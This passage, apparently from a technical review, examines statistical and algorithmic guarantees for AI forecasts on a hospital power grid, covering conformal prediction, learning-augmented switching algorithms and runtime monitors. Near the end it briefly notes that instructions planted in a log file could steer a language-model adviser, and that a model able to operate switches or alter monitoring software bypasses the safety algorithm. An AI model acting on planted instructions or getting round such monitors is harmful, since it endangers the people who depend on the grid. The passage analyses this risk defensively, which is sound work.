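where the upper limit also requires that no two scores tie. The one assumption is that the calibration hours and the new hour are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

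The proof starts by ranking the new hour's score together with the 999 calibration scores. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The range misses the true demand only if the new score is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 1 percent. The proof does not depend on the quality of the network.

A bad network gets wide ranges. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the required coverage. The choice of score therefore determines how useful the sets are. The simple error score gives the same margin of 0.6 megawatts on a calm night and in a storm. An alternative is to train the network to estimate a lower and an upper limit for demand, score each calibration hour by how far demand fell outside them, and then move both limits outward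 by the threshold (or inward if it is negative). The range can then be wider for hours when the network estimates that demand is less predictable.

### How many examples a small error rate needs

The 99 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the operators might have drawn, and they have only one. If the hours are independent, the coverage from their set follows a distribution that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) derive in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. For 999 hours and a target error rate of 1 percent, it is Beta(990, 10), with a mean of 99 percent and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The true error rate has a 46 percent chance of being above 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of being above about 1.6 percent. Operators who want to be 95 percent sure that the true error rate is at most 1 percent can use the 995th smallest score as the threshold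 instead of the 990th.

Very small error rates require many calibration examples. The position (*n* + 1)(1 − α) must not exceed *n*, so *n* has to be at least 1/α − 1. With fewer examples, there is no score at that position, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every conceivable demand, which makes it always correct but useless. With 999 hours, the smallest error rate that gives a finite range is 0.1 percent. For an error rate of 10⁻⁹, the operators need 999,999,999 hours, or about 114,000 years.

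Even then the guarantee is only an average over calibration sets. At this limit the threshold is the largest score in the set, and with *n* hours of calibration data, the chance that the true error rate still exceeds 10⁻⁹ is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about three billion hours. Failure-free testing takes the same number because both calculations rely on *n* past hours in which nothing worse than the threshold happened. Extrapolating beyond the largest score would require an assumption about how quickly large errors become rare, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

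A missed forecast need not cause a blackout, so operators can tolerate some misses. If reserve generators prevent a blackout in all but one of every thousand misses, an error rate of 10⁻⁶ would be enough, which would take a million hours, or 114 years, of calibration data. But someone has to show that the reserves are that reliable when the forecast fails, and the worst forecast errors probably come in weather that also damages generators.

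### Average coverage and coverage in each case

Suppose that 5 percent of hours are stormy. If demand falls outside the predicted range in 20 percent of stormy hours and never in calm ones, the overall error rate is 1 percent. That rate satisfies the theorem, but every error occurs during a storm, when the hospital most needs an accurate forecast.

If the operators can name the groups that matter, they can calibrate each one separately. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that this gives the chosen coverage within every group, but each group needs its own 1/α examples, where α is the chosen error rate. Of 999 calibration hours, about 50 would be stormy, so the smallest error rate at which the method can give a finite range for storms is about 2 percent.

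The operators might want the stronger guarantee of 99 percent coverage for every individual input. The textbook proves that no useful method can promise this without further assumptions when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability. Any method that achieves such coverage for every possible distribution must, at every input, include each possible answer with a probability of at least 99 percent. For a numerical quantity like demand, its prediction set will have infinite length with at least that probability. A method that ignored the data and returned "any demand" 99 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise would do equally well.

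To see why, suppose the world were altered slightly so that one hour in a million had exactly the input *x* and the answer *y*, where *x* and *y* can be anything, however absurd. The method has to cover that hour too, so when it learns from the altered world, its set at *x* must include *y* at least 99 percent of the time. But only about one in a thousand samples of 999 calibration hours from the altered world would contain the strange hour. The other samples look exactly like samples from the original world, so the method must include *y* almost as often there. The difference shrinks to zero as the strange hour is made rarer, so the method must include *y* at least 99 percent of the time in the original world too. The argument is similar to the one about the function *g*, which passes every test and fails on one untested input.

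Digital inputs are finite in number, but with 10³⁰ of them, calibrating each one separately would leave nearly all with no calibration data and an infinite range. The operators therefore have to choose in advance which groups of inputs to protect, and a new kind of emergency may not fit any of them.

### When new data differ from the calibration data

The bound from the previous section also applies if conditions change once, after calibration. Coverage then falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives this version of the bound, which is just as hard to use because the distance is impractical to estimate.

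*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that corrects for covariate shift by weighting each calibration case according to how much more or less common its input has become. If storms rise from 5 to 10 percent of hours, each stormy calibration hour gets a weight of 2 and each calm one a weight of about 0.95. The operators have to know the weights or estimate them very accurately. The method can't correct for a type of storm that never appears in the calibration set, because there are no hours of that type to weight.

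Barber and colleagues' own method handles shifts of unknown form. The user fixes a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each past hour in advance, usually giving recent hours more. They prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ *wᵢdᵢ* / (1 + Σ *wᵢ*),

where *dᵢ* is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with hour *i* and the new hour swapped. If the hours are independent, *dᵢ* is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two hours.

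Suppose the grid drifts slowly, and each hour of age adds 0.0001 to that distance. With equal weights on 999 hours, the loss could reach 10 percentage points. If each weight is 0.99 times that of the following hour, the limit falls to 2 points. But the weights then add up to about 99, and the method must reserve 1/(1 + 99) of the total weight for the unseen hour, so no error rate below 1 percent gives a finite range. Giving old data less weight reduces the harm from drift but raises the lowest usable error rate.

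Barber and colleagues tested this on Australian records from the 1990s, predicting the flow of electricity between New South Wales and Victoria. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer instead of holding data back. With a target of 90 percent, the unweighted method covered 85.2 percent of cases, and most of the shortfall came in one long stretch when the flow was harder to predict. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9 percent. With the records in their original order, weighting raised coverage to 89.0 percent and made the ranges about 7 percent wider. Weighting worked less well on the 2020 US presidential election. Ranges calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone covered 74.3 percent of the other counties, and the best weighted method they tried covered 84.0 percent.

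The bounds can be pessimistic, because some shifts barely affect the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is never larger and often much smaller. In one of its examples, the older bound allows coverage to fall by more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing, while the new one still supports a range with 90 percent coverage in large samples.

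Measuring coverage before deployment misses the same failures as the other statistical checks Shakhovska and colleagues examined. When they made a model depend on an input variable that was nearly constant in the data, coverage changed by less than half a percentage point.

### A guarantee for any sequence

On the grid, operators learn the true demand an hour after each forecast, so they can correct the ranges as they go. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a single adjustable number. Let α be the target error rate and α*ₜ* the rate that the method actually uses at hour *t*. After each hour,

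α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where err*ₜ* is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With a target of 1 percent and the authors' step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.00495, which widens later ranges, and each hit raises it by 0.00005. One miss therefore cancels 99 hits.

If α*ₜ* falls below zero, the method returns every possible answer. It can't miss then, so α*ₜ* rises again and never drops below −γ. Adding up the updates over *T* hours gives

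number of misses ≤ α*T* + (α₁ + γ)/γ.

If the working rate starts at the target, the last term is 3, and the grid has at most 90 misses in a year of 8,760 hours. Gibbs and Candès also bound how far the error rate can fall below the target, and both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/*T*. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the guarantee is worst-case and not just probabilistic, holding even if an adversary chooses every demand.

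However, the guarantee limits only the total number of misses, and they can all come in a row. Starting from the target rate, the method can miss in all three hours of a three-hour storm, then return "any demand" for about four days after the storm has passed. Longer runs of misses are possible after quiet periods. After 2,000 hours without a miss, the working rate has risen to 11 percent, and the method can miss 23 times in a row without violating the guarantee. A forecaster that answered "any demand" for 99 of every 100 hours and gave an empty set in the other would also have the right long-run average.

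The method can't usefully reach 10⁻⁹ either. With that target, a single miss would force it to return every possible answer for about a billion hours. Engineers also can't simply clip α*ₜ* to cap the ranges and keep them informative. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method in safety analysis for controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, states the theorem on the condition that α*ₜ* isn't clipped.

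Gibbs and Candès tested the method on real stock price volatility, with a target of 90 percent coverage. The version without updates failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed within the variation expected from chance. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so a week of poor coverage could go unnoticed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods by adjusting the step size over time. But those bounds limit the error in the working rate, and they become bounds on coverage only if coverage varies smoothly with that rate.

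Holding the long-run average very tightly also has a drawback in ordinary conditions, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. An ideal forecaster with exactly a 1 percent chance of a miss each hour would average about 88 misses a year, with a standard deviation of about 9. A method that never allows more than three misses above target has to suppress some of this variation by widening its ranges for reasons unrelated to the hour ahead.

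Gui and colleagues find where this tradeoff begins. Suppose a method must keep its error rate within a constant times *T*^(−β) of the target on every sequence. If β is at most 1/2, the method can still match split conformal prediction's rate of improvement on independent data. It does this by running the split method and overriding it only when the total number of errors is about to leave the permitted band. If β is above 1/2, some loss of hour-by-hour accuracy is unavoidable. The adaptive method with a fixed step size has β = 1, the strictest case.

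### From coverage to the cost of decisions

A prediction set becomes useful for control when a planner prepares for the worst case inside it. The planner considers each possible schedule, finds the highest cost that any outcome in the set could cause, and picks the schedule for which that cost is lowest. If the set has 99 percent coverage, the actual cost stays at or below the planned worst case with a probability of at least 99 percent. For the other 1 percent there is no limit at all. (Some algorithms that take advice also accept a range with a stated coverage probability, as Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*.)

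*End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2024) applies conformal calibration to a large battery that buys and sells electricity. Each day a network predicts a set of possible prices for the next 24 hours, and a planner uses the set to decide when to charge and discharge. The usual approach trains the network to predict prices accurately and calibrates it afterwards. Yeh and colleagues instead included calibration and planning in the training loop, so the network learned which forecast errors cost the most. They also let the network learn the shape of the set, rather than restricting it to a box or an ellipsoid.

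Their method scored up to 42 percent better than the best conventional box and up to 209 percent better than the best conventional ellipsoid, on an objective combining profit with battery wear and spare capacity. Coverage stayed close to the target when they drew training and test days at random. When they trained on the first 80 percent of days and tested on the rest, as a real operator would have to, their method still gave better results, but coverage fell below the guaranteed level. The more flexible shapes tended to lose more coverage than the box.

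Planning a day at a time also leaves less calibration data. The prediction set has to contain all 24 prices at once, so a year supplies 365 calibration examples instead of 8,760. With 365 examples, the smallest error rate that still gives a finite prediction set is 0.27 percent.

The training method needs access to the network's internals, although the final calibration does not. Christianson's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), therefore places the study in its second half, on methods that go beyond the black box. The first half covers algorithms that use black-box advice, including the work with Rutten that raised the open question about safety-critical use.

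Coverage counts a narrow miss and a disastrous one alike. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, control the size of losses instead. They start from an existing method called conformal risk control, in which a dial λ sets how aggressively the system acts, and turning it up never reduces the loss in any case. Given *N* past cases and a maximum possible loss *B*, the user picks the highest λ for which

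(*B* + sum of the *N* past losses at λ) / (*N* + 1) ≤ the permitted loss.

The expected loss in the next case is then within the limit, provided that all the cases are exchangeable. The formula uses the largest possible loss for the new case, so the method requires the loss to have a maximum.

A low average loss can include rare disasters, so Yeh and colleagues extended the method to conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent of days. For a cutoff *t* fixed in advance, this average is at most *t* plus 100 times the expected loss above *t*. The method controls this upper bound instead of the plain loss. For this measure, the loss in some cases may also fall as λ rises.

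They again trained the network with this step included. In the battery task, where λ scales every trade up or down, average profit was 7.2 to 22.6 percent higher than when they applied the same risk limit after training. The second task was finding growths in colonoscopy images, and the limit applied to the share of diseased pixels that the model missed. With a 1 percent limit, conventional calibration wrongly flagged as much as 80 percent of healthy pixels. Training with the limit in place reduced false alarms by 23 to 42 percent on average across the limits they tested.

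Strict limits on rare losses greatly reduced profit. With calibration after training, a loose limit of 10 units on the average loss over the worst 10 percent of days left an average profit of 35.6 units after penalties. A limit of 2 units over the worst 1 percent left 1.8 units. Much of this drop comes from the formula, which divides a maximum loss of 100λ by 0.01 to get 10,000λ. With 364 calibration days, the stricter limit would hold the operator to at most 7.3 percent of full trading scale, even if no past day had made a loss.

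The 100λ came from the largest losses in the training and validation data. A day with a worse price spike would break the assumption, and the proof would no longer apply. The battery can also meet any limit by trading less or not at all, whereas a hospital grid has no setting that guarantees zero loss.

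## Algorithms that follow AI advice and cap the cost when it is wrong

A hospital grid needs a schedule every hour, even when the AI's schedule is bad. Learning-augmented algorithms take the AI's schedule as advice and decide each hour whether to follow it. They need no uncertainty estimate and assume nothing about how good the advice is. They guarantee a limit on total cost, even if an adversary writes the advice.

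### Consistency and robustness

The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. In hindsight, the lowest possible cost is $1 per day of the season, up to $100. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid $199 instead of $100, so the competitive ratio is just under 2. Grid operators face the same choice when demand drops and a generator isn't needed. They can keep it idling and burn fuel every hour, or stop it and pay once to restart it later.

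Suppose the skier now gets a forecast of unknown quality. In their September 2026 survey of learning-augmented algorithms, Zhao and colleagues work through a rule that Manish Purohit and two co-authors published in 2018. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a lower λ means more trust. If the forecast is 100 days or more, the skier buys on day 100λ. If it is shorter, the skier waits until day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, those are day 50 and day 200:

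| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | $149 | $100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | $149 | $50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | Under 100 days | $1 a day | $1 a day | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | $299 | $100 | 2.99 |

The rule's competitive ratio is at most 1.5 when the advice is perfect (its consistency) and at most 3 whatever the advice (its robustness). In general, the rule has consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ, so a skier who wants to pay within 10 percent of the optimum when the forecast is perfect has to accept a worst case of 11 times the optimum. For large purchase prices, no deterministic rule can improve one of these ratios without worsening the other.

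Some simpler methods don't cap the cost. For example, a skier could toss a coin to decide whether to follow the forecast completely or ignore it. If the forecast is for a short season, following it means never buying skis, which costs an unlimited amount if the season never ends. Because the skier has a half chance of doing this, the average cost is unlimited too. Zhao and colleagues also warn against confusing robustness with smoothness, a bound that grows with the size of the forecast error. A smoothness bound doesn't cap the cost if the error can be unlimited.

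### Adaptive Online Switching

The skier makes one irreversible decision, while a grid scheduler makes a new one every hour. In the model of Rutten and colleagues, the operator sees the current hour's costs, picks a schedule *xₜ* and pays

*fₜ*(*xₜ*) + ‖*xₜ* − *xₜ*₋₁‖.

The first term is the cost of running that schedule for the hour, and the second is the cost of switching from the previous one. The running cost can have almost any shape, as long as a single schedule is cheapest and the cost rises by at least α for each unit of distance from it.

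The algorithm, Adaptive Online Switching, alternates between two strategies. The first follows a filtered version of the advice. Each hour it picks the schedule that minimises the running cost plus twice the distance from the network's suggestion, so if the suggestion is very expensive in that hour, it picks a cheaper one nearby. This strategy does well on good advice, but its cost has no cap when the advice is bad. The second strategy, the fallback, greedily picks the cheapest schedule for the current hour and ignores the cost of switching from the previous one. Its competitive ratio is at most 2/α (or 1 if α is above 2), whatever the advice.

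While it follows the advice, the algorithm checks every hour whether it can afford to leave. It adds up

- what the advice has cost since the algorithm last joined it,
- the cost of changing over to the greedy schedule,
- the greedy schedule's cost for this hour, and
- a reserve for changing back.

The algorithm stops following the advice when this total is below 1 + δ times the advice's cost over the same period, including the current hour. Suppose δ is 0.5, the advice has cost $900 so far, and following it for another hour would cost $100. The limit is then 1.5 × $1,000 = $1,500. If the greedy schedule costs $80 this hour and each changeover costs $200, the total is $900 + $80 + $400 = $1,380, so the algorithm leaves the advice. If each changeover costs $300, the total is $1,580, and the algorithm has to keep following the advice, however bad it looks.

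After leaving the advice, the algorithm follows the greedy schedule until that schedule's cost since the departure exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1 + δ times the advice's cost over the same period, plus γ times the advice's total cost since the algorithm last joined it. The comparison also adjusts for changes in the distance between the two schedules. Once the threshold is exceeded, the algorithm returns to the advice and starts a new cycle.

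These tests ensure that the total cost never exceeds 1 + δ + γ times the cost of following the filtered advice, however good or bad the advice is. Let η be the total distance between the advised schedules and the optimal ones, divided by the optimal cost. If the operator can find each hour's minimum exactly, the competitive ratio is at most

(1 + δ + γ)(1 + 4η).

With perfect advice η is zero, so the consistency is 1 + δ + γ. The second bound doesn't depend on η:

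((12 + o(1)) / γ) × (2 / (α + δ(1 + α)))^(2/(αδ)),

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as α, δ and γ approach zero. For α = δ = γ = 0.5, the leading term is 24 × 1.6⁸, or about 1,030 times the optimal cost. Those values are far from zero, so this figure is only indicative. The exact formula in the paper's appendix gives about 3,700.

The greedy strategy alone guarantees a ratio of 4 at this α. Adding the network's advice improves the guarantee to 2 when the advice is perfect, but weakens it to 3,700 when it isn't. Operators would want good evidence about the network before accepting that tradeoff, and they don't have such evidence for a black box.

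### Why the cap can be enormous

An example in Christianson's thesis shows how such large numbers arise. Positions lie on a line, the cost of a move is its distance, and every strategy starts at 1. The permitted positions are 0 and 2 in the first round, 0 and 4 in the second, 0 and 8 in the third, and so on. The advice is always to move to the far position. The best strategy in hindsight is to move to 0 in the first round, at a cost of 1, and stay there.

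But the advice may still turn out to be right. The next round could permit only the advice's current position, and an algorithm that had moved to 0 would then have to travel all the way out, roughly doubling its total cost. An algorithm that must keep its cost within 10 percent of the advice's can therefore shift at most 5 percentage points of its probability to 0 in each round. After 20 rounds its expected cost is at least 105,000 times the optimum. In general, the worst case grows exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess over the advice's cost, even with randomisation.

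In Rutten and colleagues' model, the running cost rises with distance from the cheapest schedule, so the algorithm eventually abandons advice that moves away at a steady pace. If the cheapest schedule never changes and the advice moves one unit further from it every hour, the changeover cost grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated running cost grows with the square of time. But if the advice doubles its distance each hour and α and δ are too small, the budget for leaving never reaches the cost of leaving, and there is no cap on the algorithm's cost.

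Rutten and colleagues map this infeasible region numerically. A δ of 0.5 is feasible when α is 0.5 but not when α is 0.2. Substituting the doubling strategy into their definition also shows that, at α = 0.5, no deterministic algorithm that stays less than 25 percent above the optimum on perfect advice has a bounded worst case. Outside the infeasible region, they prove an exponential lower bound, so no deterministic algorithm can avoid the growth. This bound is weak at moderate settings, though. At α = δ = 0.5 it is less than 1, which leaves open whether a cap far below 3,700 is possible.

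The algorithm also needs a memory of past costs. Many earlier algorithms use only the current costs and the previous decision. Rutten and colleagues prove that, under mild symmetry conditions, any such memoryless algorithm with a finite cap has a consistency of at least roughly 1/√(8α) when α is small. At α = 0.01 that is about 3.5, even with perfect advice. If the changeover cost grows with the square of the change, a robust algorithm can gain little or nothing from advice. In their example, staying put costs nothing, so even a tiny move towards bad advice makes the ratio infinite.

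Simpler problems have much lower caps. Suppose the decision is a single number, such as total output, and the costs are convex, meaning that a point between two options never costs more than the corresponding weighted average of their costs. The algorithm can then move part of the way towards the advice instead of switching completely. Rutten and colleagues' version has consistency 1 + δ and robustness 1 + 3/δ + 2/δ². For δ = 0.1, the cap is 231, and they prove that no deterministic algorithm can get below 5. Christianson's thesis lowers the cap from 231 to 22, and proves that 22 is the best possible if the algorithm must stay within 10 percent of the advice's cost even when the advice is imperfect.

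Real equipment also limits how far apart two schedules can be. If changing from one strategy's schedule to the other's never costs more than *D*, a deterministic algorithm in the thesis keeps the total cost below both

The two cost bounds are (1 + ε + δ) × the advice's cost and (1 + (1 + ε)/δ) × the fallback's cost + (1 + 2/ε) × *D*.

The exponential disappears, and a fixed charge proportional to *D* takes its place. The table compares worst cases when the algorithm has to stay within 10 percent of good advice:

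| Problem | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Ski rental | 11 times the optimum |
| One number, convex costs | 22 times the optimum |
| Any schedules at most *D* apart | 22 times the fallback's cost, plus 41*D* |
| No limit on distance | At least 105,000 times the optimum for some problems |

### Two power-system experiments

Rutten and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated microgrid that has no outside connection and powers an internet name server. It has an 8-megawatt wind turbine and six 2-megawatt generators. In each 15-minute period, a running generator costs between 1 and 2 units in fuel, and each megawatt of unmet demand costs 3 units. Starting or stopping a generator costs 8 units. They combined four days of traffic data from a campus network with a year of simulated wind off California to make 92 four-day sequences, and used 70 for training and 22 for testing.

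The network received the current net load (demand minus wind power) and forecasts for the next ten periods. These forecasts were perfect during training. During testing, the researchers added either random noise or a constant bias to them, which represented distribution shift.

With accurate forecasts, the network was cheaper than the greedy strategy because it avoided needless starts and stops. It remained cheaper up to a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Adaptive Online Switching with δ = 0.01 nearly matched the network when noise was low, and matched or beat the greedy strategy when noise was high. Bias was a bigger problem than noise. At a bias of around 1 in either direction, the network became very expensive, and the algorithm with δ = 0.01 cost much more than the greedy strategy. With δ = 0.1, the algorithm came close to the greedy strategy under large biases and stayed near the network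 under small ones. An operator would have to choose δ before knowing how large the bias will be.

The paper's cap does not cover this experiment. Replacing the cheapest generator with the next cheapest adds 0.2 units of fuel cost, but the switch itself costs 16, so α is at most 0.0125, which puts both settings of δ well inside the infeasible region. The theorem for limited distances is more useful here, because switching all six generators costs at most 48 units. Christianson's algorithm, set to stay within 10 percent of the network's cost, would cost at most 1,968 units plus 22 times the cost of the greedy strategy. The 1,968 units alone would pay for running all six generators for about 55 hours.

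A more realistic study in the thesis models a plant that produces electricity and steam with three gas turbines and one steam turbine. The operator sets the turbines' output every 15 minutes for a day. The fallback is again greedy and resembles the dispatch method that many power-system operators already use. The advice comes from a network that Christianson trained on 100 days of data to plan six periods ahead.

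Christianson tested two switching algorithms, one randomised and one deterministic, on forecasts with increasing noise. On average, both cost less than either the network or the greedy strategy at every noise level. A switching algorithm from 2020 did well with good forecasts but got worse as noise increased. In a second test, Christianson added up to 400 megawatts of wind power, about two-thirds of peak demand. Up to 300 megawatts, the network's advantage over the greedy strategy widened, and both algorithms came close to the network's average cost with much less variation. Near 400 megawatts, most of the network's advantage disappeared.

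These results are encouraging, but they don't follow from the theorems. Christianson chose the settings that gave the best balance between performance at the lowest and highest noise levels, which an operator couldn't do in advance. At those settings, the guarantees allow costs of up to 3.1 times the network's for the deterministic algorithm and 5.4 times for the randomised one. The average savings came from how the two strategies happened to complement each other on this plant.

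### Whether a cost cap prevents a blackout

Rutten and colleagues suggest their algorithm for safety-critical settings, and their microgrid can be used to test that suggestion. In a windless period with 12 megawatts of demand, running all six generators uses 9 units of fuel. Leaving the entire demand unmet counts as 36 units, only four times as much. In the long run, a cap of 4 or more therefore permits a permanent, total blackout at full load, and every cap in the table above is higher than 4.

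Even the schedule that is optimal in hindsight leaves some demand unmet. If demand exceeds supply by 2 megawatts for 45 minutes, the shortfall costs 18 units, while starting, running and stopping another generator costs at least 19. The optimal schedule therefore leaves the shortfall in place, and so does an algorithm that matches it perfectly. That may be reasonable for a name server, but a hospital could lose power to an operating theatre.

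One remedy is to raise the price of unmet demand, which can rule out a permanent blackout. At 1,000 units per megawatt, a permanent blackout costs over 1,300 times as much as full supply, well above a cap of 22 times the cost of the best schedule. Shorter blackouts are harder to exclude because the cap applies to the total cost. If the best schedule for a year costs 100,000 units, the cap allows another 2.1 million, enough for 44 hours of total blackout. Excluding even one 15-minute shortfall of 1 megawatt would require a price above about 2.1 million units per megawatt. An infinite price would also exclude it, but only if generators never needed time to warm up.

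Timing is a second problem. In the model, the operator sees the current period's costs before choosing a schedule, but a real operator may learn about a surge only after it has begun. The test for abandoning the advice also requires costs to accumulate first. With the 10 percent setting on this microgrid, Christianson's deterministic algorithm can't abandon the advice until it has cost 1,920 units. At the original price of 3 units per megawatt, that is more than 13 hours of total blackout at full load. Even then, the algorithm abandons the advice only if the greedy strategy would have cost less than 5 percent as much. Here the greedy strategy costs about 25 percent as much, so the algorithm never abandons the advice. It is still working as its theorem requires, because the blackout costs less than the cap.

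Zhao and colleagues note that, in general, a safety mechanism can act only while the signal it needs is available and the action is still reversible. They add that monitoring costs or running a conventional algorithm alongside the learned one doesn't by itself give a real system's fallback a competitive ratio, which must be proved for that particular combination.

Defenders of the approach can reply that many infrastructure problems are about money. Christianson argues that power plants and data centres have start-up and ramping costs, which make the cost of each decision depend on the one before, and that conventional methods generally sacrifice performance for reliability. Such a wrapper works with any existing model, even one that has no guarantees of its own.

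Computer caching suits this approach well. A cache keeps a few items in fast memory, and removing the wrong one means a slower read later. In *Robust Learning-Augmented Caching*, Chłędowski, Polak and colleagues (2021) tested a learned policy on memory records from 13 programs. On one program, it found 32.2 percent of requested items in the cache, compared with 4.7 percent for a classical algorithm. On another, it found 3.1 percent, compared with 4.1 percent. Simply switching between the two whenever one fell behind the other lost little performance when the learned policy was good, and did about as well as the classical algorithm when the learned policy was bad. They call this "cheap worst-case insurance", which is a fair description because every failure in caching is a delay that later savings can offset.

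Power supply only partly fits this approach. Christianson's list of features that energy problems share includes limits on power flow, on how fast generators can change output and on how much charge a battery holds, as well as the need for supply to meet demand. The power-plant and microgrid studies both turn the demand requirements into penalties. A hospital could still use a cost cap for fuel and wear if another mechanism first removed every schedule that could endanger supply. That mechanism would then provide the guarantee against blackouts, and it would have to keep the grid out of forbidden states rather than add up their cost.

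### Advice with more information

The exponential trade-offs apply to advice that consists only of a suggested action. Many learned controllers also estimate the long-run cost of each possible action, known as its Q-value, and pick the action with the lowest estimate. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) gives the wrapper these estimates too. Its algorithm limits how far its action can be from a trusted policy's action, and uses the estimates to help set that limit at each step.

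With suggested actions alone, the algorithm provably can't come arbitrarily close to both goals, because any setting that lets it exploit good advice fully raises its cost when the advice is bad. With Q-values, its expected cost approaches the optimum when the advice is good. When the advice is bad, the ratio of its expected cost to the optimum exceeds the trusted policy's ratio by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

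This is a far better guarantee than an exponential one, but it depends on stronger assumptions. Costs must change gradually with the state and the action, and the effects of a disturbance must fade while the trusted policy is in control. A plant that can enter a state it cannot recover from violates the second assumption. Costs must also be finite, so a blackout cannot be assigned an infinite cost. The guarantee applies to expected cost over a whole run, so one disastrous hour may barely change the average if the run is long.

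Other algorithms accept a forecast range with a stated probability of containing the true value. Zhao and colleagues point out that this probability helps only if the theorem for the specific problem uses it.

### Guarantees for every stretch of time

Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026), in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, address the problem of long averages more directly by requiring the guarantee to hold on every stretch of the input, not just over the whole input. In their model, each piece of advice is the best possible answer with probability 1 − β, and an adversary replaces it with probability β. Advice is perfect when β = 0, and β = 1 is the worst case.

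They also give a simple recipe that can turn almost any conventional algorithm into one that takes advice. At each step, the new algorithm follows the advice with probability τ and otherwise does what the conventional algorithm would. For a cache with 16 places and τ = 0.5, the ratio is at most 4 with perfect advice and about 13.5 with the worst advice. A standard randomised algorithm without advice guarantees a ratio of about 5.8.

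A guarantee for every stretch sounds closer to what a hospital needs, since good results in a calm spring can no longer offset a disastrous storm. But the definition permits a fixed extra cost on every stretch, which can outweigh everything else on a short one. It also compares the algorithm with the best anyone could do from the state the algorithm is already in. If bad advice has drained the battery before the storm, even a perfect operator might be unable to avoid a blackout, so the algorithm could fail to prevent one and still have a ratio of 1 for the storm.

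Dallot and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes advice quality is independent from step to step, whereas a distribution shift tends to make many forecasts in a row wrong. Their every-stretch guarantee helps here, because an operator can treat the storm as a period with β = 1. They consider the model a poor fit for problems with a single big decision, such as ski rental.

### Combining several components

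A grid may use one learned component to manage the battery and another to schedule the generators. Proved caps on each component's cost don't automatically give a cap for the whole grid. Each component's competitive ratio compares its cost with the best possible cost for the problem it was given, and other components can change that problem. For example, a battery controller could minimise its own electricity bill by selling all its charge in the afternoon, leaving the generator scheduler to meet the evening peak without a battery. Even if the scheduler does this as cheaply as possible, the whole grid can cost far more to run than necessary.

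Zhao and colleagues give sufficient conditions for a combined guarantee. In the simplest case, the system's cost is the sum of its components' costs. If the best cost for the whole system is also always at least a fraction *b* of the sum of the components' individual best costs, the system's ratio is at most the largest component ratio divided by *b*. For example, if two components each have a ratio of at most 3 and *b* is 0.5, the system's ratio is at most 6. In the battery example, *b* could be very small, because a badly timed sale raises the generator scheduler's best cost without affecting the best cost for the whole system.

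If the components form a chain and only the last one's decisions incur a cost, a different condition applies. Each link needs a proof that the best achievable cost downstream is at most *d* times the best achievable cost upstream. With three components, *d* = 10 at both links and a cap of 3 for the last component, the cap for the chain is 300. The factor *d* doesn't follow from the components' consistency or robustness, so a chain can perform badly even if each component is perfect on its own terms.

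These conditions also require each component's guarantee to hold for whatever inputs the others produce, including inputs that depend on that component's own past behaviour. The survey lists feedback loops and shared fallbacks among the open problems. Shared fallbacks matter on a small grid, where the battery controller and the generator scheduler might both rely on the same reserve generator.

### Advice from language models

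An operator might ask a language model for a schedule because it can read maintenance notes and storm warnings that a numerical forecaster doesn't use. Zhao and colleagues found no proof in the literature that any language model meets the conditions of these theorems for every input. In their view, interpreting the text better doesn't improve an existing guarantee until someone writes a new model of the problem and proves the improvement.

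A worst-case bound can still hold if its proof covers arbitrary advice. Suppose software converts the model's answer into a valid schedule, discards anything it can't convert, and passes the result to a switching algorithm. The bound then holds with the same limitations as for any other source of advice. Consistency is harder to establish because it depends on how far the advice is from the best schedule, and someone must first define how to measure that distance for free text.

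Setting the trust parameter from the language model's stated confidence is unsafe too. The probability the model assigns to a sequence of words need not match the probability that the schedule is right, and agreement among repeated answers shows only that the model is consistent. An attacker could also plant instructions in a log file that the model reads. The cap covers the resulting bad advice if the model can only suggest schedules, but the theorem no longer applies if the model can also operate switches or change the monitoring software, because those actions bypass the algorithm.

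## Switching to a trusted controller before danger

Runtime assurance keeps a system out of forbidden states, which a cap on total cost can't do. A monitor checks each action the AI proposes and switches to a trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. On the hospital grid, that means starting a reserve generator while the battery has enough charge to carry the load until the generator warms up.

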